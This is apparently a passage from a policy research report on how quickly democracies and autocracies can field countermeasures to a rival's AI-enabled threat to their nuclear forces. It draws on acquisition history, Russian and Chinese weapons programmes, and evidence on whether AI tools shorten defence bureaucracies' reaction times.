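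Replicator missed its target, but making a first delivery within nine months is impressive for peacetime. The comparison with the MRAP suggests that a fast-track programme can start quickly in peacetime, but that producing large numbers is difficult without wartime funding.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a much broader overhaul of acquisition. In its new strategy, it said it had no fully funded route for building and delivering a complete *kill chain* (everything from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it) within 24 months of a request. It would consider creating such a route, using commercial products. It also called for plans to mature new technology in middle-tier projects, and for tests tailored to each programme.

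A month later, the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act required the defence secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers equipment "expeditiously". It also encouraged competition and commercial purchases. GAO expects these changes to have lasting effects. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendation that fast-track programmes either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately.

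So far, though, most of the changes are to policies and duties. GAO found that the average delivery time for major programmes had risen again, but its data came too early to judge the reforms. It also found that most of the programmes it surveyed had acquisition staffing problems and weren't replacing people who left, which is more worrying because a new pathway still needs contracting officers.

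### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, is the most ambitious current attempt to field a strategic system quickly. President Trump ordered it on 27 January 2025. That May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, four years after the order. The average major programme takes three times as long to deliver a first capability.

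The Pentagon is using several acquisition shortcuts for its missile defence programme. A single general runs the programme and reports to the deputy defense secretary. In July 2025, Congress provided roughly $24 billion for missile defence outside the regular appropriations process. In November 2025, the Space Force used other transaction agreements for the first prototypes of orbital interceptors.

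George W. Bush also set a short deadline for missile defence, ordering in December 2002 that a limited system be ready in 2004. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had exempted its missile defence agency from many ordinary acquisition rules. The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004, 19 months after the order. But tests kept failing, and a newer version of the interceptor did not hit a target until 2014. Golden Dome could meet its deadline in much the same way, with some parts working and officials calling the result operational. Such a system would fall far short of the roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit that Pimpale's attacker needs.

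Golden Dome also fits Winter-Levy and Lalwani's expectation that rivals will notice large projects early. Russia and China criticised it in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, six months before the Space Force announced its first interceptor agreements.

### Britain's urgent operational requirements

Britain's version rests on arrangements between the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury rather than a dedicated statute. Commanders in an operation state what they need, the ministry approves it, and the Treasury traditionally pays from its reserve, so the equipment doesn't compete with the ministry's long-term programmes for money. The equipment generally has to arrive in time to help with the current operation.

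In July 2006, Britain's defence secretary announced the purchase of about 100 Mastiff vehicles, based on the Cougar, an American design that the US Marines later bought as an MRAP. The first were in Iraq by early 2007. But the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war concluded in 2016 that the Ministry of Defence had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, and that it was unclear who was responsible for identifying gaps in equipment. Both countries took far too long to decide to buy protected vehicles, though they bought them quickly after that.

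The British route's link to a current operation limits its use for nuclear forces. Britain's missile submarines are always on patrol, so officials might be able to justify an urgent purchase of new sonar or radio equipment for them. A new class of submarine would be very hard to justify that way.

### Which nuclear countermeasures would qualify

The American rules favour equipment that already exists, which suggests the following rough division.

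| Countermeasure | Suitability for fast-track routes | Main remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and dummy launchers | Good | Testing them against the rival's likely sensors |
| Commercial sensors and ground-based jammers | Good | Connecting them to military networks |
| Software that helps analysts | Good | Checking its reliability |
| Communications that carry launch orders | Mixed | Security and nuclear certification |
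| Warning satellites | Mixed | Development, launch and testing |
| Missiles, submarines and silos | Poor | Design, construction and specialised suppliers |
| Warheads | Very poor | Nuclear materials and certification |

Secrecy complicates even the easy cases. A dummy launcher works only if the enemy doesn't know which launchers are dummies, so a ministry can't advertise for suppliers as openly as the Marines did for MRAPs. Secret work also needs secure computers and people with clearances. According to GAO, the Navy had trouble with the digital design records for its E-130J, which will relay launch orders to submarines, because there were too few networks at the right level of classification.

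Certification is a bigger obstacle for any system involved with nuclear weapons. Officials have to be satisfied that the system will work when the president orders it to and will do nothing otherwise. The F-35A fighter was certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, after what a Pentagon spokesman called more than ten years of work. By then the aircraft had been in service for seven years. A government in a hurry could lower the standard, but that would raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

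The defense secretary's emergency powers don't extend to the Energy Department, which builds the warheads. Many suppliers also have no substitute. For example, one company makes the reactors for all American nuclear submarines. A DX rating, the highest priority for defense contracts, can move the Navy's orders to the front of that company's queue, but the Navy is already its main customer for reactors.

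### Delays no authority can waive

Rapid acquisition authority lets officials waive many rules about requirements, testing and contracting, but not laws that carry civil or criminal penalties. The Constitution also bars officials from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. In a real emergency, Congress could probably amend those laws and appropriate the money within weeks.

Congress can set a deadline for a weapons program, but it can't remove the engineering work needed to meet it. It required the Energy Department to be able to make at least 80 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear warheads) a year by 2030. By 2021, officials were saying they would miss the deadline because the second of two planned factories wouldn't be ready. They also lacked enough trained workers. Flight tests, crew training and the manufacture of large parts have minimum times too, although a government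 willing to take risks can overlap some of them, as the Pentagon did with MRAP armored vehicles.

In the invented example, funding takes 2 of the defender's 8 years. If reprogramming cut that to 4 months, the defender would need 6 years and 4 months, and the window for an attacker who needs 6 years would shrink from 2 years to 4 months. If decoys were enough and took a year to make, the whole response would take 3 years and 4 months, and an attacker who needs 2 years would have a window of 16 months. But that window would nearly double if officials shelved the first request for decoys for 15 months, roughly the time between the Marines dropping the MRAP request and signing a contract.

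## Whether autocracies react faster than democracies

American emergency routes exist because the ordinary process needs agreement from the armed services, the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. A leader who controls all the equivalent offices can order a project to start. Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping might therefore be able to respond to a buildup that would be too fast for Congress.

Leaders who can give orders quickly may also hear about problems late. Political scientists have studied both tendencies, though mostly in wars or domestic lawmaking.

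### Fewer people to persuade

George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002) he argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of these players grows and their views move further apart. He tested this on laws about working time and working conditions in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991, and found that coalitions of parties with very different views passed fewer important laws.

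By this logic, a dictatorship should react faster than a democracy. But Tsebelis compared democracies with one another, and passing the labour laws he studied takes far less work than building a submarine. He also warned that a dictatorship may contain several veto players who are hard to see from outside.

Russia, though an autocracy, seems to have more veto players than the United States over a nuclear launch, the fastest response of all. An American president can order a launch alone. In Russia, the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must cosign Putin's order, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

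Putin has a clearer advantage in changing official doctrine. In September 2024 he announced that Russia would widen the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, and he signed the new doctrine less than two months later. But Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the armed forces have changed their actual plans.

Autocracies may also build faster, plausibly because their governments could give new factories land and electricity without first winning planning disputes. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in expanding industry very rapidly. They discuss whether such a state could lose the race to human-level AI and still become industrially dominant. A defender in that position might produce decoys and launchers faster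 than the attacker could learn to find them.

History gives some support to the idea that autocracies react faster than democracies. Over the past 200 years, autocracies seem to have had an advantage in industrialising, on measures such as steel output and railway freight. But steel output grows over decades, so this advantage is weak evidence of how soon a government would notice that its mobile launchers had become easy to track.

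### Loyal officers and bad news

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup more than a foreign enemy tend to promote officers for loyalty, restrict large exercises, keep decisions at the top and discourage officers from sharing information with one another. She compared North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran during their 1980s war, and found that armies run this way fought badly.

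Iraq also shows how long a ruler can take to correct the problem. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980 but relaxed many of these controls only after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986. His best units then trained properly and fought much better. Saddam took more than five years to make these changes even though his army was losing battles, so a ruler whose submarines have become detectable without any obvious sign could easily take longer.

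This problem isn't common to all autocracies, though. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and ran a very effective army.

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks also divides autocracies by whether other members of the elite can punish the leader. Using data on international disputes since 1946, she found that regimes run by one unconstrained leader, or by military officers, were more likely to start a dispute involving threats or force. Civilian regimes with a constrained leader were about as peaceful as democracies. Weeks measured who started conflicts and did not directly study procurement, but her findings suggest that an unconstrained leader who feared for his arsenal would be more inclined to attack the rival's project than to wait for new launchers.

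Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) is the usual evidence that democracies perform better in war. They found that democracies won 93 percent of the interstate wars they started between 1816 and 1987, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships, though the democratic figure rests on only about fifteen cases. Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the advantage largely disappeared once he counted draws and separated countries that joined a war late from those that began it.

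Even if the original finding is right, it is mostly about things other than speed. Reiter and Stam thought democracies won because their leaders chose wars carefully and their soldiers fought well, and they found little sign that democracies got more out of their economies. Choosing carefully depends partly on open debate that exposes bad plans. Such debate could help in peacetime too, but nuclear programmes get much less of it than most policies.

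### Divided elites

Of these theories, Randall Schweller's comes closest to addressing peacetime response. In *Unanswered Threats*, he studies *underbalancing*, in which a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, decides not to react, or responds in "paltry and imprudent ways". He argues that it depends on whether elites agree about the threat, whether they are split into factions, whether society is divided, and how vulnerable the government is at home. These factors are distinct from the type of government.

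Schweller tested the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the South American war of 1864 to 1870, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. He concluded that fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance. The cases cover governments that prepared for war in peacetime or failed to, but Schweller judged how adequate each response was rather than how fast it came. Two of his three sets of cases are also about democracies.

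His definition also relies on hindsight. Stangler's review, also called *Unanswered Threats*, quotes it as requiring that the aggressor be impossible to appease and that the state's own efforts be essential to stopping it. Officials arguing over a rival's new AI system would not yet know either of those things, so some of what later looks like underbalancing is reasonable doubt.

### Russia after the missile defence treaty

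In December 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and it left in June 2002. According to TASS's *Putin briefed on successful Sarmat ICBM test*, Putin said in May 2026 that the withdrawal had forced Russia to rethink its strategic security, and that work on Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle launched by a large missile, began in 2004. By that account Russia noticed immediately and took about two years to start work on the weapon.

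Fielding the new weapons took far longer. In March 2018 Putin presented several of them in a televised speech, including these five nuclear-capable systems.

| System | Status according to Putin, May 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal air-launched missile | On duty since 2017 | Russia has used it in Ukraine |
| Avangard glide vehicle | On duty since 2019 | First regiment complete in December 2021, second perhaps still unfinished in March 2026 |
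| Sarmat heavy missile | On duty by the end of 2026 | Two known successful flights |
| Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile | Final stage of work | Nearly a dozen failed tests |
| Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo | Final stage of work | Still in development |

Two of the five Russian weapons are in service 24 years after the ABM Treaty ended. Avangard, the only one of the two with intercontinental range, entered service about 17 years after the American withdrawal, and Soviet engineers had started working on the idea in the 1980s.

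Russia's Sarmat missile replaces a Soviet one that entered service in 1988, so Russia would have needed something like it even without American missile defences. Development began around 2011. The first tests slipped from 2015 to 2017, and the missile missed its 2018 date for entering service. The Carnegie Endowment reports that political pressure rose sharply in 2021 but did little to speed up the work. Russia planned three test launches that year, reduced them to one, and then postponed that one until April 2022.

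That flight succeeded. The next known test, in February 2023, probably failed, and in September 2024 a Sarmat exploded and left a large crater at its launch silo. Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* lists another failure in November 2025. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026), the second success came on 12 May 2026, a week after the head of the plant that makes the missile was reportedly arrested on corruption charges.

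Satellite images from June suggest that crews may have loaded a Sarmat missile into a silo in Siberia. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, notes that Russia has previously waited for three successful tests before putting such a missile into service, and that it is unclear whether a third has taken place. If the Sarmat enters service this year, the programme will have taken about 15 years, much the same as the American and French programmes described earlier. Russia could save some time by lowering its test standard, but the missile might not work.

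Russian officials repeatedly announced progress on the Sarmat missile that hadn't happened. The head of the design bureau said in November 2022 that Sarmat was already in serial production. A year later, the state news agency reported that the first regiment was on "experimental combat duty". According to *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024), the authorities were still claiming that the missile was in active service when it exploded in 2024. As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues judged that no Sarmat was on duty.

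These statements fit the theory that subordinates give autocrats good news, but they don't show what Putin heard in private. He admitted in October 2025 that Sarmat wasn't operational. The officials may have told him the truth while misleading foreign governments or protecting themselves from public blame.

Russian procurement has bureaucratic politics too. An opinion piece in The Insider describes a rivalry between missile design bureaus in the late 1960s so bitter that people called it the "little civil war". More recently, two bureaus competed for the new heavy missile, and a third, which makes solid-fuelled missiles, opposed building it. These bureaus have no formal veto, but a leader who relies on them for technical advice will struggle to know which one to believe.

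Governments with central control over industry also have to choose what to produce first. Russia says it has replaced about 90 percent of its Soviet-era ICBMs, a figure that hasn't changed since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Russian factories may have prioritized production for the war in Ukraine.

Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles much sooner than it could build new ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that arming the bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on every ICBM could take several years. Putin could order all three at once, so these differences come from the physical work involved, not from how quickly he decides.

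### China's silos

China is the best example of a nuclear autocracy building quickly. For decades it kept only about 20 silo-based ICBMs. In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute reported that satellite images showed China building about 120 silos near Yumen, in the northwest. Within two months other researchers had found two more fields, bringing the total to around 300 silos. Digging at Yumen began in early 2020, and the Pentagon believes China finished building all three fields in 2022.

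A comparable American project shows how veto players can block a democracy's plans. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know which shelters to hit. Local opposition was fierce, and President Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981. The Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos.

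China spent at most three years building the silos, but that excludes the time it took to decide to build them. The date of the decision is secret. If the silos are a response to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, China waited almost 18 years before it started digging. If Xi ordered them soon after taking power in November 2012, it waited about seven years. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Xi wanted a bigger arsenal mainly for political leverage over the United States. If he is right, the silos are even weaker evidence of how fast China reacts to a technical threat.

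China also loaded missiles into the silos more slowly than it built them. In December 2025, nearly six years after the digging began, the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found silo lids in western China that didn't work properly, and had linked this to corruption. Nobody has confirmed the report publicly, but if it is true, China's leaders had a smaller deterrent than they thought.

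### The purges in China's high command

In 2023 Xi's anti-corruption campaign reached the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based nuclear missiles. He replaced its commander and political commissar that summer, and the party later expelled two former defence ministers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff.

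Those investigations effectively reduced the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, from seven members to two, one of them Xi. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported Zhang's formal removal on 28 August. By then newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In September the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the party and the military, and important posts were still vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

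In Tsebelis's terms, a commission of two has fewer veto players than one of seven, so it should decide faster. Most analysts who have commented worry more about what Xi will be told. In Newsmax's *'Nobody Is Safe'* (2026), Jonathan Czin, a former CIA analyst, said nobody in the leadership was safe now. Other experts quoted there thought the purge made an already secretive command more opaque and a near-term attack on Taiwan less likely. An analysis reposted in Instapundit's *XI’S GOTTA HAVE IT* describes Zhang as one of the few generals who could probably tell Xi what he needed to hear.

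If a rival learned to track China's launchers, the officers best placed to notice would be in the Rocket Force. Reporting it would mean admitting that their own concealment had failed to Xi Jinping, who has already purged their commanders. Schweller's theory doesn't settle whether the purges make a strong response more likely. Xi may have removed factions that would have argued over what to do, but the remaining generals may agree with him out of fear rather than because they share his view of the threat.

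Outside observers have inferred all of this, and the purges have not stopped the buildup. China kept loading missiles into its new silos after purging the Rocket Force's commanders. Removing corrupt procurement officials could even improve the next generation of weapons, though for now their successors have good reason to avoid signing anything risky.

### The same total, with different slow stages

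The record doesn't support a general rule that autocracies react faster. Russia spent about as long on its Sarmat missile as democracies spend on comparable weapons. China built missile silos very quickly, but possibly after waiting a long time to start. There are too few nuclear states for a proper statistical test, and they differ in money, existing designs and urgency at least as much as in political systems.

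Type of government is a better guide to which stage of a response will be slow than to how long the whole response will take. The democracy in the invented example needs 8 years: 1 to notice, 1 to interpret and decide, 2 to fund, and 4 to build. An autocracy might also need 8 years: 3 before its leader accepts the bad news, 6 months to decide, 6 months to move the money, and 4 years to build. A law that cut funding time to 4 months would save the democracy 20 months and the autocracy only 2. Honest reporting that got the autocracy's leader to accept the news after 1 year instead of 3 would save it 2 years.

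An autocrat's speed should depend on what the rival is building. Xi would learn about thousands of American interceptors in orbit from the news, even if his generals were afraid to tell him, and he could order new missiles without a vote. Software that finds his launchers would be much harder to respond to quickly, because the warning would have to come from the people responsible for hiding them. The Soviet navy spent years unaware that American forces were following its submarines, and it got an important clue from a foreign spy.

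The attacker Pimpale describes needs 2 to 5 years to complete its buildup. If the defender started at the same time but took as long as Russia has taken over its Sarmat missile, about 15 years, the attacker would have a window of 10 to 13 years before the defender's response was ready. If the defender decided at once and built as fast as China built its silos, it would need about 3 years, and the window would be at most a year. If that same defender first spent 7 years deciding, the window would be 5 to 8 years.

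## Whether AI can speed up defence bureaucracies

Officials in both democracies and autocracies spend much of the reaction cycle reading, writing and approving documents. AI systems can now do much of the reading and writing, so they might shorten the cycle without a new law or leader. The time saved depends on what happens to each document after it is drafted.

### What defence ministries use

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million since the launch, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By late September a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than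 2 million users in one week* (2026).

That is very fast for an organisation of more than 3 million people, but user counts are a poor guide to time saved. The counts are also hard to reconcile. Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI every day, while the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, reported that 1.6 million had used the platform at all in its first six months.

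Most of the time savings that officials claim are for single tasks. Michael said AI could draft an annual report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. The officer who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force said an AI agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Both men want people to use the tools, and neither claim comes from an independent test.

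Even if the claimed saving on reports is accurate, it is small for the department as a whole. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures in Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would free about 140 full-time staff. They could do more useful work, but most of these reports do not delay any weapon.

Other tools are closer to the reaction cycle. The Pentagon began testing AcqBot, a program that drafts contract documents, in early 2023. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to help commanders draft plans and test them in simulations. The commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first. A similar tool could help staffs with the last stage of the cycle, rewriting war plans after a change in doctrine.

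Chinese researchers make even larger claims. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. This is the university's account of its own system, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders use. Generous and colleagues argue that China has already tightly integrated its AI companies with its armed forces, while the United States lacks the computing infrastructure and agile procurement to use its best models for many important defence needs.

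Time saved on individual tasks may not make a whole department more productive, though the evidence here comes from civilian departments. In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial separately and did not find robust evidence that the time saved had improved the department's productivity.

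Secrecy is another reason for caution about the American figures. The Pentagon cleared the first version of GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information, but a plan to hide missile submarines from a new sensor would be highly classified. Michael said secret work needs a cloud cut off from other networks, and that the department needs more computing capacity. The department has asked for close to $30 billion for this in fiscal 2027.

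### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has run a better-documented series of tests called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It asked AI tools and human staff to produce *courses of action*, or outline plans for a military problem, such as which aircraft should strike which targets.

In the second experiment, in 2025, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so catching them took expertise. Developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Major General Robert Claude expected later versions to make fewer mistakes.

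The third experiment went better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable. Human teams took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) says only that "at least one" tool made fewer errors than the humans. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, which organisers added by hand, so it was a weak test of whether developers had fixed the sensor problem.

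Still, the results are good evidence that AI can help a staff plan an air operation. They are much less relevant to a buildup that takes years. Saving 18 minutes could matter a great deal once missiles are in the air, but it would make almost no difference to how long a defence ministry takes to acquire new launchers.

### Why the cycle falls only to 6.2 years

Amdahl's law, which earlier limited the attacker's weapons research, limits the defender's bureaucracy too. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. The parts of a process that don't speed up set the limit. In symbols, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster,

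**new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)**

Take the invented defender who needs 8 years: 1 to notice the threat, 1 to decide, 2 to fund an answer and 4 to build it. Suppose half of the first four years is paperwork, and AI does that paperwork ten times faster. Paperwork is then 2 of the 8 years, so *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 10:

**8 × (0.75 + 0.025) = 6.2 years**

Doing the paperwork ten times faster shortens the whole cycle by less than a quarter. Better AI would add very little, because the cycle would still take 6 years even if the paperwork were instant.

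| Effect of AI on the defender | Length of cycle | Window if the attacker needs 6 years | Window if the attacker needs 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Paperwork in the first four years is 10 times faster | 6.2 years | About 10 weeks | 4.2 years |
| The same paperwork is instant | 6 years | None | 4 years |
| Paperwork is 10 times faster, including 1 year of it in the building stage | 5.3 years | None | 3.3 years |

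So using AI to speed up paperwork could be decisive against a slow attacker but nearly useless against a fast one. The last row matters because builders have paperwork too, including contracts, test reports and safety cases. Officials should look for ways to save time there as well as in the Pentagon's budget offices.

Half may be too high an estimate for the share of early work that is paperwork, because a lot of what looks like paperwork is waiting. An official who finishes a budget request in an afternoon still has to wait for the annual budget calendar. But missing a deadline by a few weeks can cause a year's delay, so saving a little time sometimes has a large effect. The general in the earlier example, who became convinced of a threat just after the services had submitted their plans, could have gained a year if AI had helped the analysts finish two months sooner.

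Physical supply is harder to speed up. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to a Defense Logistics Agency official in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency hopes to use AI to predict shortages and order parts earlier. Ordering earlier could help more than writing orders faster, but prediction works best for parts the armed forces already use, because a new item such as a decoy launcher has no record of past demand to learn from.

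### The people who check the work

The formula assumes that speeding up one stage leaves the others unchanged. But when AI speeds up writing, the next stage can slow down, because somebody has to read what the AI produces. The best evidence comes from software companies, which adopted AI early and keep detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, packages of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. Ten months later the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. Other things at the company changed too, so the paper's main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller: it multiplied output by 1.46.

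Over the same period, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped partly with more human review but mostly by handing review to AI tools, which went from reviewing about 19 percent of changes to 84 percent. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

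The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A software company can often undo a bad change quickly. Officials certifying a system that carries nuclear launch orders have much less room for error, so they would probably have to keep the human reviewers and accept the queue.

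AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in the company's code projects started since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and He and colleagues could not rule out that the effect on older projects was zero. This is another bad sign for defence ministries, because nuclear forces rely on a lot of old equipment and software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI coding tools increased the amount of code written more than the amount of software released. Using all three generations of tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and finished releases by 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps did not.

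Demirer and colleagues think human bottlenecks explain most of the gap. In their model, AI output is a poor substitute for the human work that comes after it, so even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount. If defence works the same way, an office that writes twice as many proposals won't get twice as many weapons. They caution that their estimates may not apply outside software, so a procurement office could do better or worse.

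The bottleneck may also ease, as MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect improving AI to be able to address it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed already used AI to understand code changes or guide their reviews. But 89 percent also checked whether AI-written review comments were valid, so a good deal of the human work remained.

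### Earlier warning and quicker belief

A government might gain more from using AI to detect threats than to write memos about them. AI could compare satellite images, shipping records and scientific papers that no team of analysts has time to examine together. Pruet and colleagues say AI systems can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Generous and colleagues go further and expect that a government with AI will be able to make decisions in real time.

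In the invented example, if AI helped a government notice the threat and decide what to do in two months instead of two years, the cycle would fall from 8 years to about 6 years and 2 months, almost the same saving as from faster paperwork. If AI also sped up the funding paperwork tenfold, the cycle would take about 5 years and 3 months, and an attacker who needed 6 years would have no window.

A warning system that finds more real threats will probably also raise more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI screens 1,000 foreign projects and only one is dangerous. If the system catches that one and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, analysts get about 21 warnings, 20 of them false. They still have to work out which one is real, so the backlog moves from finding threats to interpreting warnings.

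Leaders also have to believe the warning, and another report is unlikely to persuade them. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

A navy might convince political leaders of the danger by using AI to search for its own submarines. If the AI found a submarine from ordinary recordings and the captain later confirmed the position, a minister could understand the danger without understanding the software. This is the strongest reason to think AI could shorten the political part of the cycle, because leaders could watch a demonstration instead of arguing about forecasts. It could help an autocrat even more, because he would depend less on officers who fear that reporting bad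 news will hurt their careers. But those officers may also control the AI's data and decide which results he sees.

### Danzig's wired jaw

Richard Danzig compares a military that can't absorb AI to a dinner guest whose jaw is wired shut, and the comparison applies to the defender as well as the attacker. GenAI.mil reached millions of users within a year of launch, but this is weak evidence against him because opening a chatbot is the easy part of assimilation. By June, 50,000 Pentagon staff had signed up for training, a small fraction of the users, and there was still a waiting list.

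The offices meant to make the tools trustworthy have had more trouble. In October, GAO reported that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told GAO they could have used its help in that time.

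Results from He and colleagues also support Danzig. Developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, but had nearly doubled after about nine months. Their company gave them unlimited access to the tools and encouraged them to experiment. A ministry that waits for a crisis before adopting AI could spend a large part of that crisis learning how to use it.

Mobilising computing power could cause a similar delay. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring *compute mobilisation latency*, the time from a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose until they are running. A country with many data centres could still be slow to put them to work on secret military problems.

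### Faster but worse decisions

AI would do harm if it helped a government choose the wrong countermeasure sooner. The US Navy lost time in the 1960s when its decoys turned out to be invisible to Soviet radars. In the invented example, faster paperwork saves 1.8 years, but choosing a useless countermeasure and starting again would add 6.2 years. On average, the faster process would still save time unless it raised the chance of such a mistake by more than about 29 percentage points, which would take very bad advice from the AI.

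An average is the wrong guide for some decisions, though. A bad choice of decoy mostly wastes time and money, but a leader who wrongly believes an AI warning could order a strike on a rival's data centre or put missiles on alert. Several experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about AI shortening the time leaders have to decide. If a rival's buildup will take years, a government gains little by deciding in an afternoon instead of a week.

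A defence ministry could spend some of the time AI saves on testing. If it finished its paperwork 1.8 years early, it could take three months to test its decoys against the best sensors and AI it has and still field them about a year and a half sooner.

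## Whether AI helps the defender as much as the attacker

A defence ministry can test its decoys only against the AI it has. If the attacker has better AI, decoys that passed every test might still fail. How much this matters depends on how far behind the defender is, and on whether AI can help it produce countermeasures quickly.

### A lag of four months or more

Most of the best AI models are *closed*, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer. Other developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download and run such an *open* model. Open models are the obvious source of AI for a state with no significant AI industry, such as Russia.

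Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that many points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 the following April, so the lag looks longer when measured by a single developer's pace.

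Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

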